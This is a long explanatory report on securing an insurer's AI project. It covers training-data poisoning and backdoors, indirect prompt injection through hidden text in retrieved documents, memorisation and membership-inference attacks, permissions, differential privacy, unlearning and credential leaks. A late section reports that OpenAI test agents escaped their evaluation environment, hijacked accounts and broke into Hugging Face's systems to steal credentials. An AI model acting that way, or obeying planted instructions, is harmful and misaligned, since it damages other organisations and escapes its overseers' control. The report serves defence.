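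In March 2026, the Australian government and its partner agencies, including NCSC-NZ, added advice on outside data to their joint supply-chain guidance. They recommend putting the data on dedicated, isolated machines, scanning it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. Isolation is worthwhile even if the scan finds nothing, because some datasets can run code when a program processes them, and isolation limits the damage to other systems. It doesn't keep poisoned text that passes the scan out of training.

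### Duplicate and outlier checks

An attacker in a hurry may write one poisoned record and produce hundreds of slight variations. Fuzzy matching, which finds texts that are similar but not identical, can expose them, and the NSA recommends it for ordinary data quality too. A more careful attacker can easily avoid repetition. For example, Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles.

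Outlier detectors look for records that differ statistically from the rest, and they have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three detectors on poisoned fine-tuning examples that resembled normal ones. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that are correct. Defences can also fail when the defender knows the attack in advance. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes tests of several defences, some tuned to the exact method and target, and concludes that poisoning can survive this kind of filtering.

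Results for images with text are much better. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter that caught an average of 98.44% of poisoned items across many attacks, while wrongly removing 5.38% of the clean ones. If a filter for insurance claims did equally well, and 250 of the 20,000 claims were poisoned, it would flag about 246 of those and about 1,060 clean claims. Fewer than one in five flagged claims would be poisoned, and about four poisoned claims would remain. Even a small amount of remaining poison can matter. In one *TraceGuard* test, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after the filter removed everything it detected, compared with 1.6% when the researchers removed all the poison.

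NSA's May 2025 guide also proposes adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Experiments published that October weaken this advice considerably. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold, the backdoor worked almost as well. More clean data may still help against random errors, which neural networks tolerate well.

### Comparing models and controlling who can write

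NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating any whose answers differ from the others'. Whether this works would depend on how the insurer divides its claims. Suppose one labeller has altered 250 of them. If the insurer splits the data by labeller, only one model learns from the altered claims, and it may stand out. If it splits the data at random into five sets of 4,000, each set gets about 50 altered claims, which could be enough to plant the same backdoor in all five models, and their answers would then match. The comparison also needs test claims that happen to contain the trigger. The agencies accept that the extra cost may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

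Restricting who can write to the data store directly addresses access, the obstacle Anthropic identified. The insurer can let each labeller change only the claims assigned to them, let only the training pipeline write to the final dataset, and hold user corrections in a separate area until someone reviews them. These restrictions are particularly important for contractors. Souly and colleagues note that contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary might infiltrate them, although researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

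Access rules can't stop a dishonest labeller, because labellers have to be able to write labels. A second person can check their work by relabelling a random sample. If a labeller handles 2,000 claims and alters 250, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one altered claim. If the labeller alters only 15, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 46% (0.95 to the power of 15). The check also assumes that altered labels look wrong to the second person, and a clever attacker would choose borderline cases.

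### Planted instructions in retrieved documents

An attacker can influence a system through the text it retrieves, even if the model was never trained on that text, because the model cannot reliably distinguish retrieved text from instructions it should follow. This is called indirect prompt injection, which NCSC-NZ describes as the model mistaking part of the data for an instruction.

Suppose the insurer adds repair estimates from garages to the store that holds its policy documents. One estimate contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to state that the policy covers the full amount. A handler who opens the file won't see it. When the handler later asks whether the policy covers this repair, the search finds the estimate because it concerns the same car, and the hidden instruction becomes part of the model's input. The model may then give the answer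 the garage wanted. If the model is an agent that can send email, a hidden instruction could also cause it to forward other customers' documents.

The planted text can be a false statement instead of an instruction. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. Five documents would be only 0.005% of a store of 100,000, but the size of the store makes little difference because the search passes only a handful of passages to the model. The attacker's documents just have to outrank the others on the targeted question.

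Text that a model retrieves can also activate a backdoor planted during training. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who puts a trigger phrase on a website so that a poisoned model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves a page from that site.

Hashes and signatures offer little protection here because they would only confirm that the estimate is the file the garage sent. Controlling who can add documents helps more. The insurer can also keep outside documents in a separate store from its own policies, convert files to plain text so that reviewers can see hidden lines, and show handlers which document each answer came from. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, using surrounding software that allows only listed commands, isolates the agent from other systems, and asks a person to confirm anything risky. These limits work whether the bad instruction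 came from a retrieved document or from poisoned training data.

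## What happens when confidential data goes into a model?

Training data can cause harm even if nobody has tampered with it. The insurer's 20,000 claims contain names, phone numbers, diagnoses and suspicions of fraud. A model trained on them may repeat some of that text, or an outsider may use the model to work out whether a particular person's claim was in the training data. A search may show a claim to an employee who isn't allowed to read it, and logs may keep copies for years.

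### Models that repeat their training text

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and sometimes does so by memorising unusual passages. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text and found sensitive passages from its training data in the output. Later work, reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), showed that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data, and prompt length.

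Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a detail must appear in fine-tuning data before a model reproduces it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, to a dataset with 75,000 ordinary examples. After fine-tuning four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, they prompted each model with the words that preceded a detail and checked whether its answer contained the detail. An attacker who knew the surrounding text could prompt a model the same way with ordinary access.

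The attack recovered 46.9% of the details that appeared five times in Gemma-2-2B's training data, and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. With Gemma-3-1B, it recovered almost nothing at ten repetitions but 61.7% at 50. To rule out that some details were easier to learn, the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 details, repeated a different number of times. Recovery rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

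These rates are probably too high for the insurer's claims sorter, because Noor and colleagues trained their model to fill in missing private details, whereas the insurer's model sees phone numbers only in its input and learns to output a category. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied this situation with real records from a Munich hospital. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to write follow-up plans from discharge reports, then prompted it with the text before each name. It completed one name correctly, the same number as before fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the model gave 91 correct completions, up from 25 before fine-tuning, but each total covered only 15 different names.

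The two studies disagree about repetition. In the hospital data, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers, for example, appeared very often but had little to do with the task. Noor and colleagues controlled the repetition themselves, so their study is the better evidence that repetition increases the risk. The hospital data suggests that an auditor can't use these counts to predict whose details will leak. Deleting duplicate files won't remove all repetition, because the same phone number can appear in ten different letters about a long dispute.

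### Finding out whose records were in the data

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer alone can reveal confidential information. If the insurer trained a model only on claims under investigation for fraud, anyone who learned that a neighbour's claim was in the data would know about the investigation.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, run the record's text through both the fine-tuned model and the original public model. They look only at the places where the fine-tuned model's best guess for the next token is wrong. Even there, fine-tuning tends to have made the correct token more likely if the record was in the training data. The score compares the upward changes with the downward ones:

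score = total rise in the correct tokens' log-probabilities ÷ total fall

A high score suggests that the record was in the training data. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier method identified 17.5%.

The test used equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, which makes the attack look more reliable than it often would be in practice. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 claims, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would flag about 66 of those and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 40% of the flagged claims would have been in the training data. The attacker also needs the text of each record and the model's token probabilities, which the insurer can withhold.

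The type of fine-tuning matters too. On one set of news articles, detection fell from 82.6% when the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights to 1.5% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. But Noor and colleagues used LoRA throughout and still recovered most of the repeated details from some models. In their tests, a leading membership score was barely better than chance at predicting which details would come out. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) prove in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that protection against either membership inference or extraction doesn't guarantee protection against the other. A reviewer therefore needs to see a direct extraction test, in which someone plants invented details in the training data and tries to get the model to reproduce them.

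### Permissions in a shared index

Suppose the insurer puts policy documents, claim files and investigators' notes into one search index. All staff may read the policies, but only investigators may read the notes. The search software can enforce this by checking the user's permissions on every request.

OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, can check permissions before or after the search. Checking afterwards removes forbidden documents from the results before the model sees them. This is simple, but if the 20 best matches are all investigators' notes, a claims handler gets nothing, even if a useful policy document was next on the list. Checking beforehand limits the search to documents the handler may read.

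*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested permission checks on 10,000 simulated histories of an AI agent that talks to several people. Without the checks, the search put forbidden items into 82% of the model's inputs. With checks before ranking, none appeared in 200,000 inputs, and the search also found more of the permitted information because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. This result depends on the software identifying every reader correctly and on every item having the right label. In Liu's design, if a summary draws on two documents and nobody can separate their contents, only people who may read both can see it.

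Filtering the model's answer is a poor substitute. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a filter stopped a model from copying passages of 20 tokens from its documents. An attacker who asked three questions, adapting them along the way, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts because the model could paraphrase them. The risk may also grow when the insurer upgrades its model. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen models and found that those better at following instructions tended to leak more of the documents, because they also followed an attacker's instructions better.

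An AI assistant that respects file permissions can still expose confidential data if those permissions are too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to view, but many can view far more than anyone intended (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Old group memberships and folders open to the whole company did little harm when finding a sensitive file took hours, but an AI assistant can find one in seconds. Extra safeguards can also fail. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' own sent and draft folders despite rules meant to block this.

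Permission for a whole document may also be too broad. A claims handler may need to see a claim's repair costs but not its medical notes, so *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the customer, the business area and the individual field, all enforced outside the model. Even with these checks, a model can combine permitted details to reveal something sensitive. If one document gives the date of an accident and another lists staff absences, the model might identify the injured employee.

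### Permissions in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning a model on the investigators' notes removes the option of checking, at each request, whether the user is allowed to see them. The training changes the same weights the model uses to answer everybody, so nobody can switch off what it learned from the notes when a claims handler logs in. Software that scans answers for confidential information doesn't solve this, because it can't tell which training documents an answer came from.

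*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) proposes a strict rule that only people with permission to read every document used in fine-tuning may use the model. Suppose the insurer has 12,000 motor claims, 7,000 home claims and 1,000 claims by its own staff. If it trains one model on all of them, perhaps only two managers can use it. If it trains on motor claims alone, the whole motor team can use the model, but the model learns nothing from the other 8,000 claims. Microsoft, where the researchers work, has built a version of this rule into a product that fine-tunes models for business customers.

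The rule makes sense for a model that writes free text. It is stricter than necessary for a sorter if the surrounding software shows handlers only one of three categories. A category could still hint at something confidential, but it can't contain a stranger's phone number. The insurer would lose this protection if it later let staff chat with the same model.

### Copies in prompts and logs

A retrieval system adds documents to the model's input, so a log of full prompts also keeps copies of those documents. An investigator may be allowed to ask about a fraud case, but the case notes then end up in the log, where the administrator who maintains it can read them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls this secondary leakage and lists monitoring systems and caches among the places where it happens.

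The insurer needs some logs to investigate attacks. It can record document numbers instead of document text, restrict who may read full prompts, and set a date for the software to delete them. If a provider runs the model, the insurer also has to find out what the provider keeps and for how long.

### Leaving data out and removing identifiers

The most reliable defence is to leave confidential information out of the training data. The insurer can easily test whether its sorter needs the medical notes by training one version with them and one without, then comparing how well the two sort the same set of claims kept out of training.

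If the model needs the records, the team can remove names, addresses and phone numbers. This works best for ordinary insurance claims. If someone in a village of 300 people claims for a concert harp crushed by a fallen church bell, every neighbour would know whose claim it was even without the name. Removing the harp, the bell and the village as well would leave little to learn from. Rare records are also more likely to leak from the model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models disproportionately memorise unique or oddly formatted text.

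Automatic tools miss ordinary identifiers too. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a method for anonymising documents before retrieval that still had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on company emails. Removing names and places can also make documents harder to find, in one case by up to 35%.

Synthetic data consists of invented records that a program generates from the patterns in real ones. NCSC-NZ suggests it where a project needs sensitive content, but cautions that synthetic data and anonymisation only limit what an attacker gains from an extraction attack and don't prevent one. The generator learns from real claims, so it may copy the harp claim almost unchanged. If the team tells it to avoid rare cases, a model trained on its output won't learn to handle them. NCSC-NZ also recommends giving real data preference or more weight because synthetic data can introduce bias,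 so a team has to balance privacy against accuracy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one claim. Because training involves chance, each dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

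Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely an outcome can become because of one claim. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1 times, at ε = 1 about 2.7 times, and at ε = 5 about 148 times. A smaller ε therefore means stronger privacy. The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit, often 0.00001.

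During training, the program calculates how each example would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. So one unusual example can't have a large effect, and the noise hides much of the effect that remains.

What ε = 5 means in practice depends on how easily someone could have guessed the secret anyway. Liu, Evans and Xiong give a formula for the highest chance of reconstructing a record, where p is the chance of guessing it without the model:

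highest chance = e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1 + 1/p) + δ

If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a phone number, the limit on that chance at ε = 5 is about 1 in 6,300. For a diagnosis the attacker had a 1% chance of guessing, the limit is 60%, compared with 2.7% at ε = 1. The guarantee covers only one record. If a customer has ten claims in the data, their combined ε is ten times as large, so 5 becomes 50 and the limit is meaningless. Bhatt and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for companies, whose secrets are usually spread across many related documents.

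Experiments have produced better results than these limits promise. When Noor and colleagues repeated their attack on models trained with ε = 5, they recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. They caution that a stronger attack might succeed. The cost was a large loss of accuracy on two ordinary tasks, sorting news by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another:

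| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Llama's error rate on news topics rose from about 10% to 22%, and VaultGemma did no better on sentence pairs than random guessing among the three possible answers. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because the researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for every kind of training. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training. They also found that its results varied considerably between runs.

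Training a base model with differential privacy doesn't protect the claims that an insurer adds later. Google trained VaultGemma this way from the start, and its developers detected no memorisation of the original training data. But after Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, they recovered 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

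If a customer asks the insurer to delete her claim, an engineer can find it in the database but not in the model, because each claim slightly changed a very large number of weights and later claims changed the same weights again. AWS considers retraining the only fully effective remedy. This is manageable for the insurer, which can return to the open-weight model it downloaded and fine-tune it again on the other 19,999 claims. An organisation that trained a large model from scratch would have to repeat all of the training.

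Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this by adjusting the trained model until it behaves as if it had never seen the record. Developers usually check the result by asking the model about the deleted information, and many models pass. However, the information may still come out when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role, according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reports that seven common measures frequently overestimated how much models from three families had forgotten. Unlearning can also remove too much, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests are poor at detecting either failure.

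Some of the negative results may understate how well unlearning works. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that certain tests give the model substantial new information, so they may teach it the fact again instead of revealing that it had remembered. Unlearning can also reduce leakage in general. Szep and colleagues applied it to one set of names, of patients and other people, then tested the model with different names. They found it among the most consistent of the defences they compared. That protection is useful, but the result suggests that the model became less likely to produce names in general, which doesn't prove that any particular record is gone.

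Since retraining is the dependable method, the insurer needs a deletion plan before it trains anything. The team has to record which claims went into each version of the model, or the insurer can't tell the customer whether her claim was used. It also has to keep the cleaned data and settings needed to repeat the training. The plan has to set a deadline for retraining after a request, within any legal limit, and assign someone to destroy the old weights and their backups. Information that people are likely to want deleted is better kept in a retrieval store than in the weights.

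Deletion from a retrieval store needs checking as well. Many vector databases, which hold the embeddings used for search, hide a deleted entry but leave it on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 entries from one such database and recovered all 500 embeddings from its files. In a separate test on 98 biographies, they turned deleted embeddings back into text and recovered 25.5% of the people's names. The method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, and an attacker would need access to the raw files or a backup. The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which also makes copies in old backups unreadable if no copy of the key survives.

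### Red flags for confidential data

A reviewer can spot many of these problems without studying the model:

- Engineers have copied production records, meaning live customer data, into notebooks. A notebook saves code together with its output, so a few claims displayed during a test stay in the file and go wherever the code goes.
- Prompt logs, caches or data exports have no expiry date, or nobody knows who is responsible for deleting them.
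- One search index serves several departments through an account that can read everything.
- A fine-tuned model has users who couldn't open the documents behind it.
- The team describes its data as anonymous, but nobody has tried to identify people from it or extract planted details from the model.
- The team promises differential privacy but can't give ε and δ, or say whether the guarantee covers one claim or all of a customer's claims.
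- The deletion procedure stops at the main database and omits training copies, embeddings, backups and old models.

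## How do AI projects leak credentials, and how far can an intruder get with them?

Extracting confidential details from a model is slow, and an intruder with the right credential doesn't need to do it. With the credential that the insurer's training pipeline uses to read its data, an intruder can read all 20,000 claims in storage. If the credential also allows writing, the intruder can relabel claims before the next training run. The damage depends on where people have left copies of a credential and how much access it gives.

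### Why AI projects have so many keys

Even a small AI project connects to many services. The insurer's team might need separate keys for the claims database, cloud storage, the rented machines and the site that hosts the open-weight model. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, also finds in public code keys for retrieval databases, search services that feed documents to models, and experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of each training run.

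Data scientists also tend to copy keys as they work. An engineer who wants a quick look at the claims types a key into a notebook, and the key is saved in the notebook file. A colleague copies the notebook to start another experiment. Someone else turns the code into a script and types the key on the command line, and the computer saves it in the command history. When the team moves to a shared cluster, a group of machines that runs jobs for many people, somebody puts the key in a common settings file so every job can read it.

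GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses the credentials that a malicious library collected from 6,943 machines. Each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and 59% of the machines were automated build machines, which whole teams share.

Keys also spread from one organisation to another. A container image is a package containing a program and everything it needs to run, and developers usually build new images on top of existing ones. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of public AI apps on three hosting sites, found that Replicate, one of the sites, had left a token for its official Hugging Face account in an app's image. The same token was in the images of 76 other apps. In total, the study found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 apps, about 0.5% of the nearly one million apps it covered. Most of the tokens were in source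 code, even though Hugging Face already scans for them.

Some apps write credentials to their logs. The researchers' software flagged 936 apps on Hugging Face for this, and a manual check of 500 of them confirmed 94, which suggests about 176 in all. Many of the false alarms came from apps that logged only the first few characters of a key. The study covered only public apps, so it doesn't show how often this happens inside companies.

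Agents add another place where keys can leak. Many connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in late 2024, and each connection has a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when tested. This is partly because many official setup guides show users where to paste a key into the file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that give a model access to a tool. In that analysis, 88% of servers need credentials, and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a system that can issue limited access that expires.

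An agent can also leak a key that never appears in its code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) looks at add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. A developer may write a key into an add-on's plain-language instructions. One of the add-on's programs may also print a key on the screen, which puts the key into the model's input, and from there it can reach the prompt logs. Most scanners look for keys in program code, so they miss these leaks.

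### A Microsoft link that stayed open for three years

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link. The link contained a token that gave anyone who had it access to Microsoft's cloud storage. In *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the security company Wiz reports that it followed the link in June 2023 and found that the token opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Among them were backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

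The token also allowed users to change and delete files. The models were in a format that can contain code, so an intruder could have replaced them with malicious versions to attack anyone who downloaded them. Microsoft (2023) disabled the token two days after Wiz reported it, and said the leak had exposed no customer data.

The link was set to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. Microsoft's own scanner had also found the link, but the company wrongly recorded the finding as a false alarm. Administrators had no list of such tokens to check, because the user's browser creates them and the storage service keeps no record. To cancel one, an administrator must replace the account key used to make it, which also cancels every other token made with that key. Microsoft now recommends links that last an hour or less and open only the files the recipient needs.

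### How often keys leak

GitGuardian searches public GitHub for credentials that developers have written into their code. In 2025, the company counted 28.65 million new credentials in public commits (saved changes to a project), 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

Much of the growth came from people writing more code. Public commits grew by 43%, faster than leaks, so leaked credentials per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.94). Leaks of AI keys grew faster than commits, but more people were using AI services, and GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during the year. The 81% increase therefore doesn't show that the average user of an AI service became more careless.

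The totals also depend heavily on GitGuardian's software. The company's previous report counted 23.8 million leaked credentials for 2024. The new one implies about 21 million for that year, after GitGuardian improved its filter for false alarms and rescanned older data. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such counts are a vendor's measurement and not a census. A counted credential may never have worked, and an attacker may never have used it.

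For an in-house project, the figures for private code matter more. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the gap to developers being less careful with code that outsiders can't see. That is plausible, but internal repositories are also more likely to contain code for real systems, while a public one may hold a student's project that connects to nothing and needs no credentials. The internal repositories also presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, who may not be typical.

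Even if the exact ratio is unreliable, an intruder who gets into a company's code has a good chance of finding more keys there. In October 2025, attackers copied 28,000 repositories from the consulting division of the software company Red Hat, affecting about 800 organisations. They claimed that credentials in the files had let them into customers' systems. Intruders can also find keys outside code. In 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025, the credential appeared only in chat messages, support tickets and similar tools, where people often paste keys while fixing something urgent.

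In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that had worked when it found them in 2022, and 64% still worked. A year earlier, the share was nearly 70%. These results depend less on GitGuardian's judgement than its totals do, because a test login either works or fails. Some of the working keys probably belong to abandoned projects with nothing to steal. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites another study in which many leaked credentials also worked long after the leak. GitGuardian thinks owners leave old keys alone because replacing one might break a program they have forgotten about.

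All these figures come from a company that profits when organisations worry about leaked credentials, so its counting method is worth checking. Still, the academic study of AI apps leaves little doubt that the problem is real.

### Whether AI assistants leak more keys

Developers who write code with an AI assistant seem to leak credentials more often. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, contained a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggested that less experienced developers may be part of the reason, since they may not know the risks and may ignore the assistant's warnings. Of the developers active on public GitHub that year, 54% had made their first commit during the year. But GitGuardian didn't compare beginners with experienced developers, so its explanation is only a guess.

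The length of the commits explains the gap at least as well. From April, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as the average, so they would contain about twice as many leaks even if every line were equally risky. By December the lengths were similar, and the leak rate had fallen to 13 credentials per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working without an assistant. Inexperience is a weaker explanation because Claude Code was growing quickly and presumably attracting more beginners while the leak rate fell. GitGuardian also credits a better model released in late September for the drop, although the rate had peaked in July and August.

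GitGuardian's 3.2% figure for the year can't be an average of the monthly rates, because the highest of those was 31 credentials per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A fair test would compare commits of similar length by the same developers, with and without the assistant. For now, the insurer has no good reason to ban coding assistants over this, but it should scan their code as carefully as code written by people.

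### The Hugging Face breach

Datasets can carry malicious code. Some come with a loading script, a small program that fetches and arranges the data. Others include settings that the processing software interprets, and a flaw in that software can let an attacker run commands hidden in those settings. *Your Space is My Zone* cites earlier research that identified malicious loading scripts as one of the two main ways to attack Hugging Face users.

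In July 2026, Hugging Face itself became the victim. Its machines process datasets that users upload, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what happened when one of those datasets was malicious:

1. The dataset used a loading script and a flaw in the handling of settings to run code on a processing machine.
2. The intruder went from that limited foothold to control of the underlying machine.
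3. It collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters.
4. Over a weekend, it used them to move into several internal clusters.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had changed any public models, datasets or apps.

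Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A human attacker might have given up, but software can easily try thousands of alternatives, so a defence that blocks most attempts may not be enough. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to researchers who reviewed the activity.

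Hugging Face closed both routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Users had received similar advice in June 2024, after an intruder reached credentials they had stored on the site for their apps. A platform that hosts many customers' apps is an attractive target because it also holds many customers' keys.

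In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but they refused because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need it.

The insurer runs the same risk on a smaller scale whenever an engineer opens an outside dataset on a machine that can also read the claims. It can switch off loading scripts, choose formats that hold only data, and keep credentials off the isolated machines where it quarantines new datasets. Keeping credentials off those machines is the most important precaution, because it still helps when someone finds a previously unknown flaw.

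### OpenAI's alerts and repairs

According to OpenAI's technical report on its side of the incident, many of its research jobs shared one credential for an internal service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the research network, and they traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert may have been easier to dismiss because people expect odd behaviour from a test of hacking skills.

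A second alert followed on 5 July, after the internal service had gone down. OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new jobs and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The breach of Hugging Face's production systems began four days later. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found in the agents' files. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* covered the public announcement on 21 July.

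OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI was running other evaluations and might have started more. But the staff who saw the first alert had no rule for when to stop a test, and the decision depended on how serious the activity looked at the time.

The company's repairs deal with both the technical weaknesses and the decision:

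- Research jobs can connect only to a short list of approved destinations. The limits also cover indirect routes through shared services, and a job can't change its own limits.
- Risky code runs in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Two independent sets of network controls surround it, one at the virtual machine and one at the cluster.
- Staff who receive a severe alert may end the experiment. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

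The 30-minute rule is the easiest of these for a smaller organisation to copy. It makes pausing the default, so a tired engineer doesn't have to prove first that something is wrong. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate when it already knew what the agents had done.

### One key for 200 jobs, or 200 keys

Sharing a credential, as happened at OpenAI, is a common shortcut. Suppose the insurer runs 200 automated jobs that prepare data, train models and update search indexes. Together they use 50 data stores, but each job needs only two. Suppose also that each job has a 0.5% chance of leaking its key in a given year, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what separate keys change and what they don't.

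With one shared key, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

With 200 separate keys, the chance that at least one leaks is also 63%, but each leak does much less damage. The shared key has to open everything that any of the jobs needs, so leaking it exposes all 50 stores, whereas leaking a separate key exposes two.

| | One shared key | 200 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
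| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 63% | 63% |
| Data stores that one leaked key opens | 50 | 2 |
| Average number of stores exposed in a year | about 32 | at most 2 |
| Jobs that stop when the team cancels the leaked key | 200 | 1 |
| What the access log shows | The same name for every job | Which job's key the intruder used |

The number of jobs that rely on a key may matter as much as the number of stores it opens. If cancelling a key would halt all 200 jobs, the team will be tempted to wait until it is sure someone has misused the key. Microsoft's storage tokens had the same drawback, because cancelling one also cancelled others. With a separate key for each job, the team can cancel a key first and investigate afterwards.

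If the team gives all 200 keys the same broad permissions, an intruder who steals any of them could still open all 50 stores, though the log would at least show which key was used. Separate keys also don't help much if all 200 jobs run on one machine and the intruder controls it. If engineers paste the keys into settings files by hand, they will probably forget some of them, so the insurer needs software that issues and cancels keys automatically.

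### Giving each job its own short-lived key

That software is usually a vault, a protected service that stores credentials and hands them out according to fixed rules. A training job at the insurer could use one like this:

1. The system that starts the job gives it a digital identity, which proves which job it is.
2. The job shows this identity to the vault and asks for access to the claims.
3. The vault checks its rules, records the request and issues a key that expires in an hour.
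4. If the training takes longer, the job requests a new key before the old one expires.
5. When the job finishes, the requests stop and the last key soon becomes useless.

Engineers never see the key, so they can't paste it into a notebook. If the job prints it in a log by mistake, whoever finds the log next month can't use it. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities of this kind. The company sells related products, but its advice agrees with what Microsoft recommended after its own leak.

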